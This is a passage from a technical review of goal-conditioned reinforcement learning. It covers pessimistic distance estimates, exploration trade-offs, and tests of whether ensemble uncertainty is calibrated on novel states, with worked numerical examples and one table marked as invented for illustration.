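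This fits the example of the agent that moves right because the penalty is smaller there. It may also explain why recordings that cover only half a circle are a hard case, since caution based on lopsided data will be lopsided too. To correct this imbalance, Weltevrede and colleagues trained the policy to act alike in rotated versions of the same situation. With implicit Q-learning and expert data from one shoulder position, this raised the test return from 0.49 to 0.98. The method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and an irregular maze may have none. The experiments also used a single small environment and varied the position of the arm rather than the goal.

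Other work supports some pessimism for new tasks. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) trains agents for tasks they are given only after training. Versions that lowered the values of actions missing from the dataset did better overall than those that did not, and they did no worse on large, diverse datasets. These results agree with conservative Q-learning's advantage over DDPG and its recovery when the point agent had more varied data.

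A test much like the half-circle one seems to contradict Yang and colleagues more directly. He, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated soft snake robot on goals in one half of a ring and tested it in both halves. Their method, *DiSA-IQL*, adds a penalty for rarely recorded actions to implicit Q-learning. They report that it beat plain imitation, conservative Q-learning and ordinary implicit Q-learning in both halves. On familiar goals, the success rates were 100% for DiSA-IQL, 99.2% for imitation, 65.8% for conservative Q-learning and 93.3% for ordinary implicit Q-learning, so conservative Q-learning was again weak even on familiar goals.

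The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because DiSA-IQL also learns its policy by weighted imitation, and its penalty fades to zero by the end of training. The penalty is proportional to log N / N, up to a cap, where N is the number of times an action occurs in a given state. An action recorded once therefore gets no penalty, while one recorded three times gets the largest. If the experiments used this formula as printed, the gains are hard to attribute to caution about the rarest actions.

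Researchers also disagree about which goals to train on. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) reports better results on new tasks when training goals are drawn from a distribution learned from recorded behaviour rather than uniformly. GOAT's weights push towards a uniform distribution. The two approaches can be compatible because uniform sampling over all conceivable goals includes unreachable ones, while GOAT mostly evens out the distribution over pairs that a recording already connects.

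The meaning of "unseen" has also shifted since 2023, from goals outside the recorded region to pairs of states and goals that never occur in the same trajectory. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) handles these pairs without any penalty. It trains a generative model to produce states the agent might reach later, including by switching from one recorded trajectory to another, and then trains an imitation policy on a mixture of real and generated goals.

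On OGBench tasks that require stitching, this raised average success from 31% to 79% in mazes with low-dimensional states, from 29% to 56% on image-based tasks and from 13% to 52% on manipulation tasks. So large gains on unseen pairs are possible without pessimistic values. But the model learns where the recorded behaviour could lead, so it has little basis for generating goals on a side of the table that no recording reaches. It could also generate a goal behind a wall, and Lawson and colleagues' policy would then train on a false shortcut as if the agent had travelled it.

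## What caution costs in exploration

Unlike an agent that learns from fixed recordings, one that still gathers data can check whether an estimated distance is too long by travelling the route. But it usually takes the route that looks shortest, so pessimistic estimates keep it away from the routes it knows least about. Estimates that are too short tend not to last as long, because the agent tries the route and finds it longer than expected, and the next round of training then raises the estimate.

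### A known route and an unknown one

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a familiar route that takes 12 steps, or by an untried route that its ensemble estimates at 8 steps with a standard deviation of 5. The agent compares the routes by mean estimated length plus β standard deviations.

| β | Unknown route appears to take | Agent chooses | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 steps | Unknown route | How long the unknown route really is |
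| 0 | 8 steps | Unknown route | How long the unknown route really is |
| 1 | 13 steps | Known route | Another 12-step trip |

With β = 1, the agent learns nothing about the other route from the new trip, so the estimate for that route stays at 8 ± 5 and the agent makes the same choice next time. If the ensemble's errors are normally distributed, there is a 79% chance that the route it keeps avoiding is the shorter one.

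With either of the other settings, the agent learns how long the unknown route is by taking it once. If the route takes 9 steps, the agent saves 3 steps on every later trip, or 300 steps over 100 trips. If it takes 16, the agent loses 4 steps once and goes back to the familiar route. A real robot might lose much more than 4 steps, for example if the new route ends in a fall.

Setting β to 0 or −1 leads to different choices when the unknown route has a longer estimate, such as 14 ± 5. With β = 0 the agent never tries the route, but with β = −1 the route appears to take 9 steps, so the agent tries it. In the first example, any β above 0.8 makes the agent avoid the new route. MSG's best settings in the ant mazes were far above 0.8, which suited an agent that could not explore.

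### Evidence from ordinary value networks

The main evidence that pessimism hinders exploration comes from general value networks, not goal distances. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes "pessimistic underexploration" in SAC and TD3, which train on the lower of two networks' values. SAC's policy is a normal distribution over actions, and training concentrates it where this lower value peaks. If the peak is an error, the agent has to try actions far from it to find out, but the narrower distribution makes such actions rare. Ciosek and colleagues plot learned values at six states from a simulated ant's training and point to one as an example.

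Their own method computes two bounds from the same two networks. It trains the policy on the lower bound, which is the mean value minus some multiple of the standard deviation, and collects data using the upper bound, which is the mean plus some multiple. At each step, it shifts the policy's average action toward a higher upper bound, but limits the shift to keep the agent close to the policy. The shift also wastes fewer random actions, because unshifted noise goes in the direction that earlier policies have already explored as often as in the opposite direction.

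In the version with four training updates per step, the tuned settings were 4.36 standard deviations toward optimism when collecting data and 2.54 toward pessimism when training the policy. For a goal distance estimated at 12 steps with a standard deviation of 2, these settings would give 3.3 steps when collecting data and 17.1 when training the policy.

With those settings, the method reached an average return of 5,033 ± 147 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 4,586 ± 117 for SAC (90% confidence intervals). Ciosek and colleagues had tuned the settings on four other tasks, where the results were less clear. The method did somewhat better than SAC on the ant and equally well on a two-legged walker. On a running task, the scores varied too much to show which was better.

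The comparison with SAC changes several things at once, including how pessimistically the policy trains. A cleaner test kept the shift but aimed it at the lower bound instead of the upper one. This did worse on the humanoid and made little or no difference on the other tasks, so optimism helped mainly on the hardest task.

### Learning how pessimistic to be

An agent might also explore too little because its penalty is larger than necessary. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) argue in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* that no fixed penalty can be right throughout training. They measured the errors in the values of two simple variants of SAC over ten runs each, and found that the average error differed between tasks, stages of training and even random seeds.

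Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL) sets its penalty by multiplying the average difference between pairs of networks' predictions by a weight that it adjusts during training. If three networks predict 8, 10 and 12 steps, the differences are 2, 2 and 4, which average 2.7. A weight of 0.5 then lengthens the mean distance from 10 steps to 11.3. With two networks, a weight of 0.5 gives the familiar rule of taking the more pessimistic prediction. Adding networks makes the penalty less noisy but no larger on average.

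GPL adjusts the weight by comparing the bootstrapped target, which depends on the policy's next action, with the network's prediction for the recorded action. This works because the policy tends to choose actions whose values are too high, while the recorded actions are less affected by this bias. If the network predicts 20 steps for the recorded actions and the targets average 18.5, the targets are probably too short, so GPL increases the weight. If the targets average 21.5, GPL reduces it. Training already computes these differences, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

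The method assumes that predictions for recorded actions start out correct on average. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that this may not hold, because the network is trained on the same targets and can learn their errors.

With GPL added to SAC, the humanoid reached a return of 5,000 in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than with plain SAC. However, the GPL version also used more networks and more training updates per step. REDQ, an earlier method with a fixed form of pessimism, also uses more of both, so it is a fairer comparison. GPL was 2.5 times faster than REDQ.

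They also added GPL to DrQv2, a method that learns from camera images, and tested it on 12 simulated control tasks. One version, called pessimism annealing, starts out optimistic. When training the policy, it subtracts an amount from the weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks to zero as training proceeds. If the learned weight is 0.2, for example, the policy starts with a weight of −0.3 and therefore prefers actions on which the networks disagree.

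| Method | Average score after 1.5 million frames | After 3 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| DrQv2, fixed pessimism | 545 | 671 |
| Learned penalty | 620 | 720 |
| Learned penalty and optimistic start | 640 | 744 |

Most of the gain comes from the learned penalty. Cetin and Celiktutan attribute DrQv2's poor results on some tasks to a lack of exploration, but they did not report how much of each environment the agents visited. The learned penalty could also have helped by making value estimates more accurate. The optimistic start added only another 20 to 24 points, but this gain is better evidence about exploration because the change was meant to send the agent to uncertain states.

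### Practising where the networks disagree

A cautious planner avoids ensemble disagreement, but an agent learning to reach many goals can use it to help choose which ones to practise. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) draws a random set of candidate goals, computes the standard deviation of an ensemble's values for each, and picks a practice goal with probability proportional to it. If the standard deviations for three goals are 0.5, 4 and 0.5, the agent practises the second 80% of the time.

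The method assumes that the networks agree on easy goals, which they all estimate to be near, and on hopeless ones, which they all estimate to be far. They disagree most about goals that the agent reaches only occasionally. This seems to conflict with using disagreement to detect unconnected pairs, where the networks disagree because they have no data. The difference probably arises because this agent has tried and failed to reach the hopeless goals, so all the networks have learned from those failures. A fixed set of recordings may contain no such attempts. In the mazes that Zhang and colleagues mapped, the choice of goals was close to uniform early in training, before the agent had failed often enough for the networks to learn from it. The practice goals then moved away from the starting point as the agent improved.

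The method learned from less experience than the alternatives on most of 18 tasks with robot arms, a robot hand, mazes and a simulated ant, although choosing goals uniformly was competitive on some. The ensemble affects only the choice of goals, and a separate value network trains the policy, so the optimism can't directly inflate the values that the policy learns from. But if all the networks in the ensemble wrongly estimate that a goal is easy, the method rarely picks it, so the error may go uncorrected.

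When only one distant goal matters, many of the goals on which the networks disagree lie in the wrong direction. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, therefore choose practice goals that also seem to lie on the way to the target. Their reward is −1 per step, so the rule translates directly into distances. Among the goals g that the agent has already reached, it picks the one that minimises

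α · [d(s₀, g) − β·σ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α) · [d(g, g\*) − β·σ(g, g\*)]

where s₀ is the start, g\* is the target, and d and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's distances. Suppose waypoint A is 10 ± 1 steps from the start and 60 ± 5 from the target, while waypoint B is 30 ± 5 from the start and 45 ± 20 from the target. With α = 0.5 and no allowance for uncertainty, A scores 35 and B scores 37.5, so the agent practises A. With β = 1, the scores are 32 and 25, so it practises B and may learn whether B really leads towards the target.

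The method fixes β at 1 and adjusts α to keep the agent's success rate on practice goals near a set level. A level of about 50% worked best. If the agent fails too often, α rises, which favours goals that are easier to reach from the start. After reaching a practice goal, the agent moves randomly for the rest of the episode.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues report that this solved navigation and manipulation tasks that earlier exploration methods could not. They also prove, for a simplified setting, that the number of episodes the agent needs before it can achieve the target grows in proportion to the target's distance from the start and does not depend on the size of the goal space. The proof assumes that the values are linear in known features, which limits errors in a way that bootstrapped neural networks usually don't.

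### Distance and error as signs of novelty

Temporal distance can guide exploration even without an ensemble. In *TLDR*, Bae and colleagues pick goals from the agent's past experience that are many steps away. The agent uses its goal-reaching policy to get there, then switches to a separate exploration policy, so it explores at the edge of the region it knows instead of near the start.

*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) turns the distance into a reward for finding new places. At each step, the reward is the smallest distance between the agent's current state and any state it visited earlier in the episode, so an agent that stays near its own path gets almost no reward. For example, if the earlier states are 3, 15 and 40 steps away, the reward is 3.

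A pessimistic distance has the opposite effect when the agent is rewarded for being far from the states it remembers. Lengthening uncertain distances would increase the reward for unfamiliar places, so the agent would explore more. A false shortcut would discourage exploration, because a new room looks familiar if even one remembered state wrongly appears to be a step away. Longer episodes add more remembered states that could cause this error.

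In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) measure novelty by a network's error on a problem whose answer they know. They freeze a randomly initialised network f and train a second network to match it by bootstrapping. The invented reward for each step is f at the current state and action minus γ times f at the next state and action. If f is 5 now and 4 at the next step, with γ = 0.99, the reward is 1.04. In the discounted sum of these rewards along a run, every term cancels except the first value of f, so the correct value is exactly f and the method can compute the second network's error.

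The agent adds the largest such error in an ensemble to the ordinary value when it chooses an action. The error tends to be large for actions it has never tried, so the agent has a reason to try them. By contrast, the agent receives a novelty reward only after it has been somewhere.

They tested this on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent reaches the far corner only by moving right at every step. On a grid of size 50, an agent moving randomly has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of getting there in each episode. With no reward from the environment, the new method visited all 1,275 states within 10,000 episodes, even with a single pair of networks. Two methods based on novelty rewards mostly stopped finding new states early. A version that trained the second network to copy f directly, without bootstrapping, also missed some states, probably because its errors shrank too quickly.

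Results on six Atari games were mixed, and the older methods did as well or better on several. These tests also use general values and add no pessimism to the ordinary value estimates.

### Fine-tuning an agent that was trained cautiously

Yang and colleagues tested whether caution during offline training slows an agent down when it later explores. They trained robot-arm agents only on the recordings from the right side of the table. The agents then practised pushing or picking up objects on both sides, without access to those recordings.

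The agent trained with GOAT improved fastest. The agent trained with conservative Q-learning improved slowly on the new goals, as one would expect if its values made the left side look out of reach. But two imitation methods, MARVIL and GCSL, were also slow, and GCSL did about as well as an agent with no earlier training. Pessimistic values can't explain why the imitation methods were slow. Yang and colleagues suggest that a good value network helps later learning, and GCSL doesn't train one.

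All the agents also used the same method for fine-tuning, DDPG with relabelled goals, which has no penalty. The agents took random actions 30% of the time and added noise to their other actions. The test therefore measures the effect of starting from pessimistic values, and an agent that stayed pessimistic while exploring might do worse. In a second test, several agents kept their original training method during fine-tuning, but the agent trained with conservative Q-learning was not one of them.

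### Optimistic in practice, pessimistic when it counts

An agent can use different distance estimates for gathering data and for carrying out a task. It can subtract standard deviations from the estimated distance while it practises and add them when a failure would be serious. Both bounds can come from one ensemble.

In the example with two routes, an agent that practises with β = −1 tries the unknown one. If that route takes 9 steps and the uncertainty falls to ± 1, its pessimistic estimate becomes 10 steps, below the familiar route's 12, so the agent now prefers it even with β = 1. If it takes 16 steps, the pessimistic estimate becomes 17 and the agent keeps to the familiar route. Optimistic practice therefore makes a cautious agent less likely to reject good routes later, because fewer of them remain uncertain.

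The most direct evidence for this compromise is the humanoid experiment from Ciosek and colleagues. They trained the policy pessimistically in both cases and found that exploring with the upper bound worked better than exploring with the lower one. Wahab and colleagues test only the optimistic half of the compromise. Cetin and Celiktutan make a single policy more optimistic early in training than later. For goal distances, the closest match is *DISCOVER*, which uses an optimistic bound to choose practice goals and a standard algorithm to train the policy that pursues them.

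Collecting data with a different policy from the one being trained can make training unstable, because the trained policy learns from actions it would rarely take. Partly for this reason, Ciosek and colleagues limit how far exploration can move from the trained policy, and in their runs training was about as stable as with SAC. The limit also makes disastrous actions less likely, but a planner that tries whole new routes would need some other safeguard.

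Optimism also works only if the networks disagree. If they all predict 20 steps for an untried route that takes 8, subtracting standard deviations leaves the estimate at 20. The agent keeps taking its 12-step route, just as it would with a pessimistic estimate.

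## Testing whether the uncertainty is calibrated on novel states

Several defences against false shortcuts add or subtract a multiple of an ensemble's standard deviation. This helps only if the standard deviation reflects how wrong the distance estimate is. That matters most for the pairs least like the training data, where the standard deviation is also hardest to check.

### Ranking, scale and detection

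An uncertainty estimate ranks well if it is larger where the error is larger. It has the right scale if intervals built from it contain the true distance as often as claimed, which is the usual meaning of calibration. It detects false shortcuts if it is high for pairs of states that look close but are far apart or unconnected. An estimate can have one of these properties without the others. If the standard deviations for three pairs are 1, 2 and 3 steps and the errors are 10, 20 and 30, the ranking is perfect but the scale is wrong by a factor of ten.

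A planner that drops every hop above some level of uncertainty only needs to rank the hops correctly by uncertainty. If all the standard deviations doubled, doubling the cutoff would drop the same hops. Choosing practice goals by disagreement also depends little on the exact values. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with its exponential, square or hyperbolic tangent, all of which keep the goals in the same order, their results hardly changed.

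A bound with a fixed β adds β standard deviations to the predicted number of steps, so the standard deviation must have the right scale. Suppose an ensemble predicts 4 steps for a pair that is truly 20 steps apart. With β = 1, a standard deviation of 16 raises the bound to the true distance, but a standard deviation of 1.6 raises it only to 5.6. Tuning β can correct standard deviations that are too small by the same factor everywhere, but not if the factor is 1 for familiar pairs and 10 for novel ones.

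Detecting false shortcuts needs a separate measure because they are rare. Suppose a planner has 1,000 hops with predicted distances of at most 5 steps, and 50 of them are false shortcuts. A cutoff on uncertainty might remove 40 of the false shortcuts (80%) and 95 of the 950 real hops (10%). The ten remaining false shortcuts would barely affect a rank correlation over all pairs.

### A test with a withheld region

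In a simulated maze, researchers could measure all three properties by hiding part of the maze from the training data:

1. Choose a region, such as a corridor and the rooms around it, and delete every recorded transition that touches it.
2. Train the ensemble on the remaining transitions.
3. Compute the true shortest paths through the whole maze, including the withheld region.
4. Draw familiar pairs, which the remaining data connect, and novel pairs, which have one end in the region or can only be joined by going through it.
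5. Predict a 90% interval for each pair. If the errors are normally distributed, this is the mean ± 1.645 standard deviations.
6. Score the familiar and novel pairs separately.

The novel pairs with both ends outside the region are especially useful. Planners usually take waypoints from recorded states, so their false shortcuts tend to join two familiar states that no recording connects. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a simple version of this test when they removed the middle of a line in a toy problem, although they mainly examined where the networks disagreed.

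The two groups of pairs should have similar true distances. Errors tend to grow with distance, so the novel pairs could otherwise have larger errors just because their states are farther apart. The test is simplest with a point agent and a network trained to predict distance under the best policy, because shortest paths then give the true distances.

The following results are invented for illustration:

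| Pairs | Number tested | True distance inside the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Novel | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| All | 400 | 280 | 70% |

If the pairs were independent, a well-calibrated ensemble's coverage would typically vary by about 2 percentage points across samples of 200. The 88% is therefore consistent with the claimed 90%, while the 52% is far below it. A test on an ordinary sample of pairs could miss this shortfall. If only 5% of the pairs were novel, the overall coverage would be 86%, which looks acceptable.

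The direction of the misses also matters. Suppose the true distance is above the interval in 80 of the 96 misses on novel pairs. Those 80 pairs are the possible false shortcuts, and the other 16 only make the agent too cautious.

Intervals can also have high coverage and still be useless. An interval from 0 to 1,000 steps contains almost every distance in a maze but doesn't help an agent choose a route. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about predicted success. A predictor that always outputs the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same prediction for an easy task and a hopeless one. The test should therefore report the width of the intervals as well as their coverage.

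### Why rescaling on familiar pairs doesn't help

The simplest fix is to multiply every standard deviation by the same constant, chosen to make the coverage right. If the errors are normally distributed, a multiplier of 1.06 raises the coverage of the familiar pairs from 88% to 90% and that of the novel pairs from 52% to about 55%.

The novel pairs would need a multiplier of 2.33. Applying it to every pair would make the intervals for familiar pairs much too wide, with coverage of nearly 100%. For example, a real hop with a prediction of 4 ± 0.5 steps has a 90% interval that ends at 4.8, so a planner with a cutoff of 5 would keep it. With the larger multiplier, the interval ends at 5.9 and the planner would drop the hop.

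A planner could use the larger multiplier only for novel pairs, but it would first need a way to identify them. No multiplier helps if the networks all predict the same wrong distance, because their standard deviation is then zero and stays zero after rescaling.

### What conformal prediction assumes

Conformal prediction is a more careful way to rescale, and it doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed. In its most common form, researchers set aside calibration pairs with known distances and divide the size of each pair's error by its predicted standard deviation. With 200 calibration pairs and a target of 90%, they take the 181st smallest of these ratios, q, and use the prediction ± q standard deviations as the interval for every new pair. In the invented example, q would be a little above 1.645, because only 176 of the familiar pairs have a ratio below 1.645.

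The method guarantees at least 90% coverage, averaged over calibration sets and new pairs, however inaccurate the network is. The guarantee assumes that the ratios are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration pairs and the new pair is equally likely. This holds for a new pair drawn from the same source as the calibration pairs, but not for a pair from the withheld region, because that region is missing from both the training data and the calibration set.

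*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that the standard method needs adapting for time series and gives a simple adaptation, the union bound. For a ten-hop route fixed in advance, this would mean using a 99% interval for each hop. The chance that at least one interval misses is then at most 10%, even if the errors are related. However, the intervals are wider, and each hop still has to be exchangeable with the calibration hops.

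Exchangeability can also fail in familiar parts of the maze, because a planner doesn't choose pairs at random. In the earlier example of 100 waypoints that are all truly 20 steps away, the errors have a standard deviation of 4 steps, so an interval of ± 6.6 steps around each estimate contains the true distance 90% of the time. But the planner picks the lowest estimate, and its interval contains 20 only if none of the 100 estimates is more than 6.6 steps too short, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. So intervals that are calibrated on random pairs can fail almost every time on the pair the planner chooses. A good test would also score the intervals for hops on planned routes.

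Withholding several regions, then calibrating on some and testing on the others, would come closer to a guarantee for novel pairs. Pairs from the same region tend to share errors, so the sample size would be the number of regions rather than the number of pairs. A finite 90% interval would need at least nine regions for calibration, plus more for testing. The guarantee would cover only new regions of the same kind. If the calibration regions were all open rooms, it would not cover a corridor behind a thin wall.

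### Direct evidence from goal distances and values

No published study appears to measure how often intervals for goal distances or goal-conditioned values contain the truth on novel pairs. Akella, and Bohlinger and Peters, compared their predictions with real outcomes, but mostly on familiar states. Other studies measure only the error or only the uncertainty, or use the uncertainty for a different task.

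Eysenbach and colleagues expected better uncertainty estimates to make the limit on hop length less critical, but they did not test this. They did test their planner in unfamiliar houses. After training on 100 houses, they collected 1,000 random observations in each of 22 new ones and planned with the same networks. The agent reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without the planner, the policy reached less than 20% of goals at 10 steps and almost none at 20. In the house from the main experiments, the planner's success rate was near 90% at both distances. The learned distances therefore remain useful in new houses, but the lower success at 20 steps could come from false shortcuts, a weaker policy or gaps in the random observations. Success rates also don't show whether the ensemble disagreed more where its distances were wrong.

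The closest thing to a ranking test is Yang and colleagues' test of GOAT. They found that disagreement rose with the straight-line distance from state to goal and with the imitation loss, which is the gap between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. Neither quantity measures error in the predicted distance. A policy can have a high imitation loss because the recorded action was poor, even if the value networks are accurate. A distant goal makes an error more likely but doesn't show that there is one. All the state-goal pairs were also connected, so the test included no false shortcuts. And because Yang and colleagues averaged both quantities over groups of 1,000 examples, the trend could be clear even if disagreement were a poor guide for individual pairs.

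Other work measures errors without measuring uncertainty. *Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning* (2023) compares learned values in grid worlds with the average return of simulated runs, for 1,000 random goals at a time. If the networks had also output standard deviations, the same comparison would have tested whether these were the right size. *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) reports that a learned distance was reliable within the explored region, but that some areas wrongly looked farthest from the start. An agent that chose its practice goals by distance alone could get stuck practising in those areas. Errors outside the explored region can therefore also make distances too long.

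Work on ordinary value networks suggests that ensemble members often disagree too little. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an ensemble whose networks each learned from a different part of the dataset but still differed very little in practice. As a result, the ensemble underestimated its uncertainty, and the agent became more likely to take actions outside the data.

### Rejecting impossible tasks and predicting success

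*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing detection. In its grid-world benchmark, an agent trained on fixed recordings gets the highest score only if it rejects the tasks it cannot do. The paper's method measures uncertainty by the mismatch between a trained network and a fixed random one, as does the later exploration method from Wahab and colleagues, but it also takes the task or goal as an input.

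The mismatch between the two networks can reveal gaps in the data far ahead. Suppose every recorded run along a chain of states takes action a, but the policy under evaluation takes action b at the third state. The recordings never show what b leads to, so the trained network's output for b stays at its random starting value. Bootstrapping passes this wrong value back to the first and second states, so the two networks differ there too, even though the recordings cover action a at both. A measure of each state's familiarity would miss this. The same reasoning applies to a goal that lies beyond a gap in the data.

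The method did about as well as large ensembles on the benchmark, with much less computation. This suggests that disagreement can help an agent turn down tasks it cannot do. The result is weaker evidence about false shortcuts, because the benchmark score also depends on how well the agent does the tasks it accepts. Zanger and colleagues also prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the method's uncertainty estimate equals the variance of an ensemble. In that limit, the estimate would miss any false shortcut that such an ensemble agrees on.

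Francis-Meretzki and colleagues made the closest measurement to calibration. They predicted whether a robot would succeed at a task described in words, updating the probability as the run proceeded. They trained the predictors on some tasks and tested them on others, using 21 random splits. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). They show that the policy's value function minimizes this score if the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discount. Consistent with this, predictors trained by bootstrapping scored better on unseen tasks than predictors trained directly on the final outcome.

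A better Brier score doesn't always mean better calibration. If 60% of runs succeed, a predictor that always outputs 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Another predictor can get a lower, and therefore better, score by separating successes from failures, even if its probabilities are slightly miscalibrated. These results can't be converted into distances, because an undiscounted probability of success contains no information about the number of steps.

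### A robot model that ranks its errors well

Researchers have measured uncertainty more closely in learned dynamics models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. Many of these models use ensembles in the same way that distance estimators do. Their errors are easier to measure because researchers can replay recorded actions and compare the predicted states with the real ones.

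In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested RWM-U (Li, Krause and Hutter), a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. Disagreement within its ensemble of five networks lowers the reward of a policy trained inside the simulator. Singh ran the published networks on ten recorded 20-second episodes, divided into 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps.

Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the length RWM-U uses to train policies. Some of this correlation could arise because both grow with forecast length, so Singh compared disagreement with a ranking based only on the number of steps. Disagreement ranked the errors better at all forecast lengths of 8 steps or more.

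The predicted standard deviations were far too small. For a normal distribution, 68% of errors should be within one standard deviation, but only 4.6% were over 100 steps. Even one step ahead, before errors could build up, only 16% were. To cover 68% of errors, the standard deviation had to be multiplied by 6.6 for one step, 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368 steps, so no single β would be right for both short and long forecasts.

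Singh traced part of the problem to the design of the ensemble. The five networks share most of their layers, so 89% of each network's parameters are the same as the others'. The published code also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every network at each step, so their differences can't build up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh also trained models and tested them on unseen episodes, again letting each network continue from its own predictions. Three fully independent networks reached 48% coverage, compared with 42% for five networks with shared layers.

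Each network also predicts a standard deviation of its own, meant to represent random variation in the outcome. RWM-U does not use it when training the policy, and for one-step forecasts it was 1,827 times smaller than the error. The training loss explains this. It draws a sample from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalises the squared difference between the sample and the true value y. The average penalty is

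(μ − y)² + σ²

which is always smallest when σ is zero. Training therefore pushes the predicted spread towards zero, however random the robot's movements are.

Singh then tried a separate multiplier for each forecast length, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth. For the published networks, this brought one-standard-deviation coverage to within 10 percentage points of the 68% target at every length. But two-standard-deviation coverage over 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, because large errors, which an agent must anticipate to avoid rare disasters, were more common than in a normal distribution.

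The multipliers did worse on episodes the networks had not seen in training. Averaged over Singh's own models, coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target. But when Singh scored each multiplier separately on each unseen stretch and forecast length, only 72 of 180 results were close enough to the target to count as calibrated. The average was on target because intervals that were too narrow in some cases offset ones that were too wide in others.

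Testing on training episodes also made the uncertainty look better over long forecasts. The ratio of error to disagreement over 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on unseen ones, but there was no clear difference one step ahead. The unseen episodes were only mildly novel, with the same robot, gait and flat ground. The episodes used to train the published networks are also unknown. Singh trained no policies, so the study doesn't show how much the wrong scale would harm a policy.

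### Image models that drift back to familiar states

Ranking can also fail. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found this in models that learn from images, specifically the type behind Dreamer, a method that compresses images into a compact internal state and trains its policy on imagined runs. The experiments covered four simulated control tasks, with two versions of the model and five training runs each. A separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next internal state, and the disagreement among their predictions served as the uncertainty estimate.

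For each training run, Berger and colleagues picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement, which they treated as familiar, and the ten with the highest, which they treated as unfamiliar. The model predicted ten 50-step trajectories from each state. The researchers then replayed the actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the simulated ones.

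In imagined runs from the familiar starts, disagreement stayed low while the error grew. From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the familiar level, while the error kept growing. Low disagreement late in a run therefore did not indicate an accurate prediction. The predicted rewards were also too high on average.

The likely cause is that the imagined runs drift towards internal states that are common in the training data, where the networks agree on what happens next even though the real robot would be in a different state. Berger and colleagues base this explanation partly on two-dimensional plots of the internal states, which they treat as observations rather than proof. In similar plots for a model that uses joint readings instead of images, runs from unfamiliar starts became unstable, which is easier to detect because the uncertainty stays high.

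The experiment used disagreement to pick the unfamiliar starting states, so their high initial disagreement is partly built into the test. This limits what the experiment can show about detection. The group could not include unfamiliar states on which the networks agree, and those are the ones most like a false shortcut that an ensemble misses. A withheld region would avoid this problem, because the researcher decides what is novel before looking at the ensemble.

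### What may carry over to distances

Unlike these models, a distance network estimates the whole distance at once, without feeding its own predictions back in, so it has no imagined run that could drift. Multipliers such as 6.6 and 31 are specific to one robot model and should not be used for distances.

The effect of shared layers is more likely to carry over to goal distances, because Eysenbach and colleagues saw correlated errors and false shortcuts when their distance networks shared layers. Bootstrapping all the networks from one shared target may have a similar effect to feeding back an average. The networks' separate errors can't build up along a route, just as the differences between RWM-U's networks can't build up over a forecast. If the targets are independent, the separate errors can build up, which should make the ensemble's disagreement grow with distance as the error does.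 No experiment has yet tested this for goal distances.

Singh's comparison with a step count is also worth copying. Errors in learned distances usually grow with the distance, so an ensemble could rank its errors fairly well just by disagreeing more about distant goals. A test of ranking should therefore check whether the disagreement ranks errors better than the predicted distance alone. This matters most for false shortcuts, because their predicted distance is short and only the disagreement could reveal them.

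The drift that Berger and colleagues found matters more directly for methods that learn distances from imagined runs. If an imagined run slips from an unfamiliar room into a familiar one, the number of steps between them becomes a training example for the distance network, which would then learn a false shortcut. Several distance networks trained on the same imagined runs could all learn this shortcut and agree on the wrong distance.
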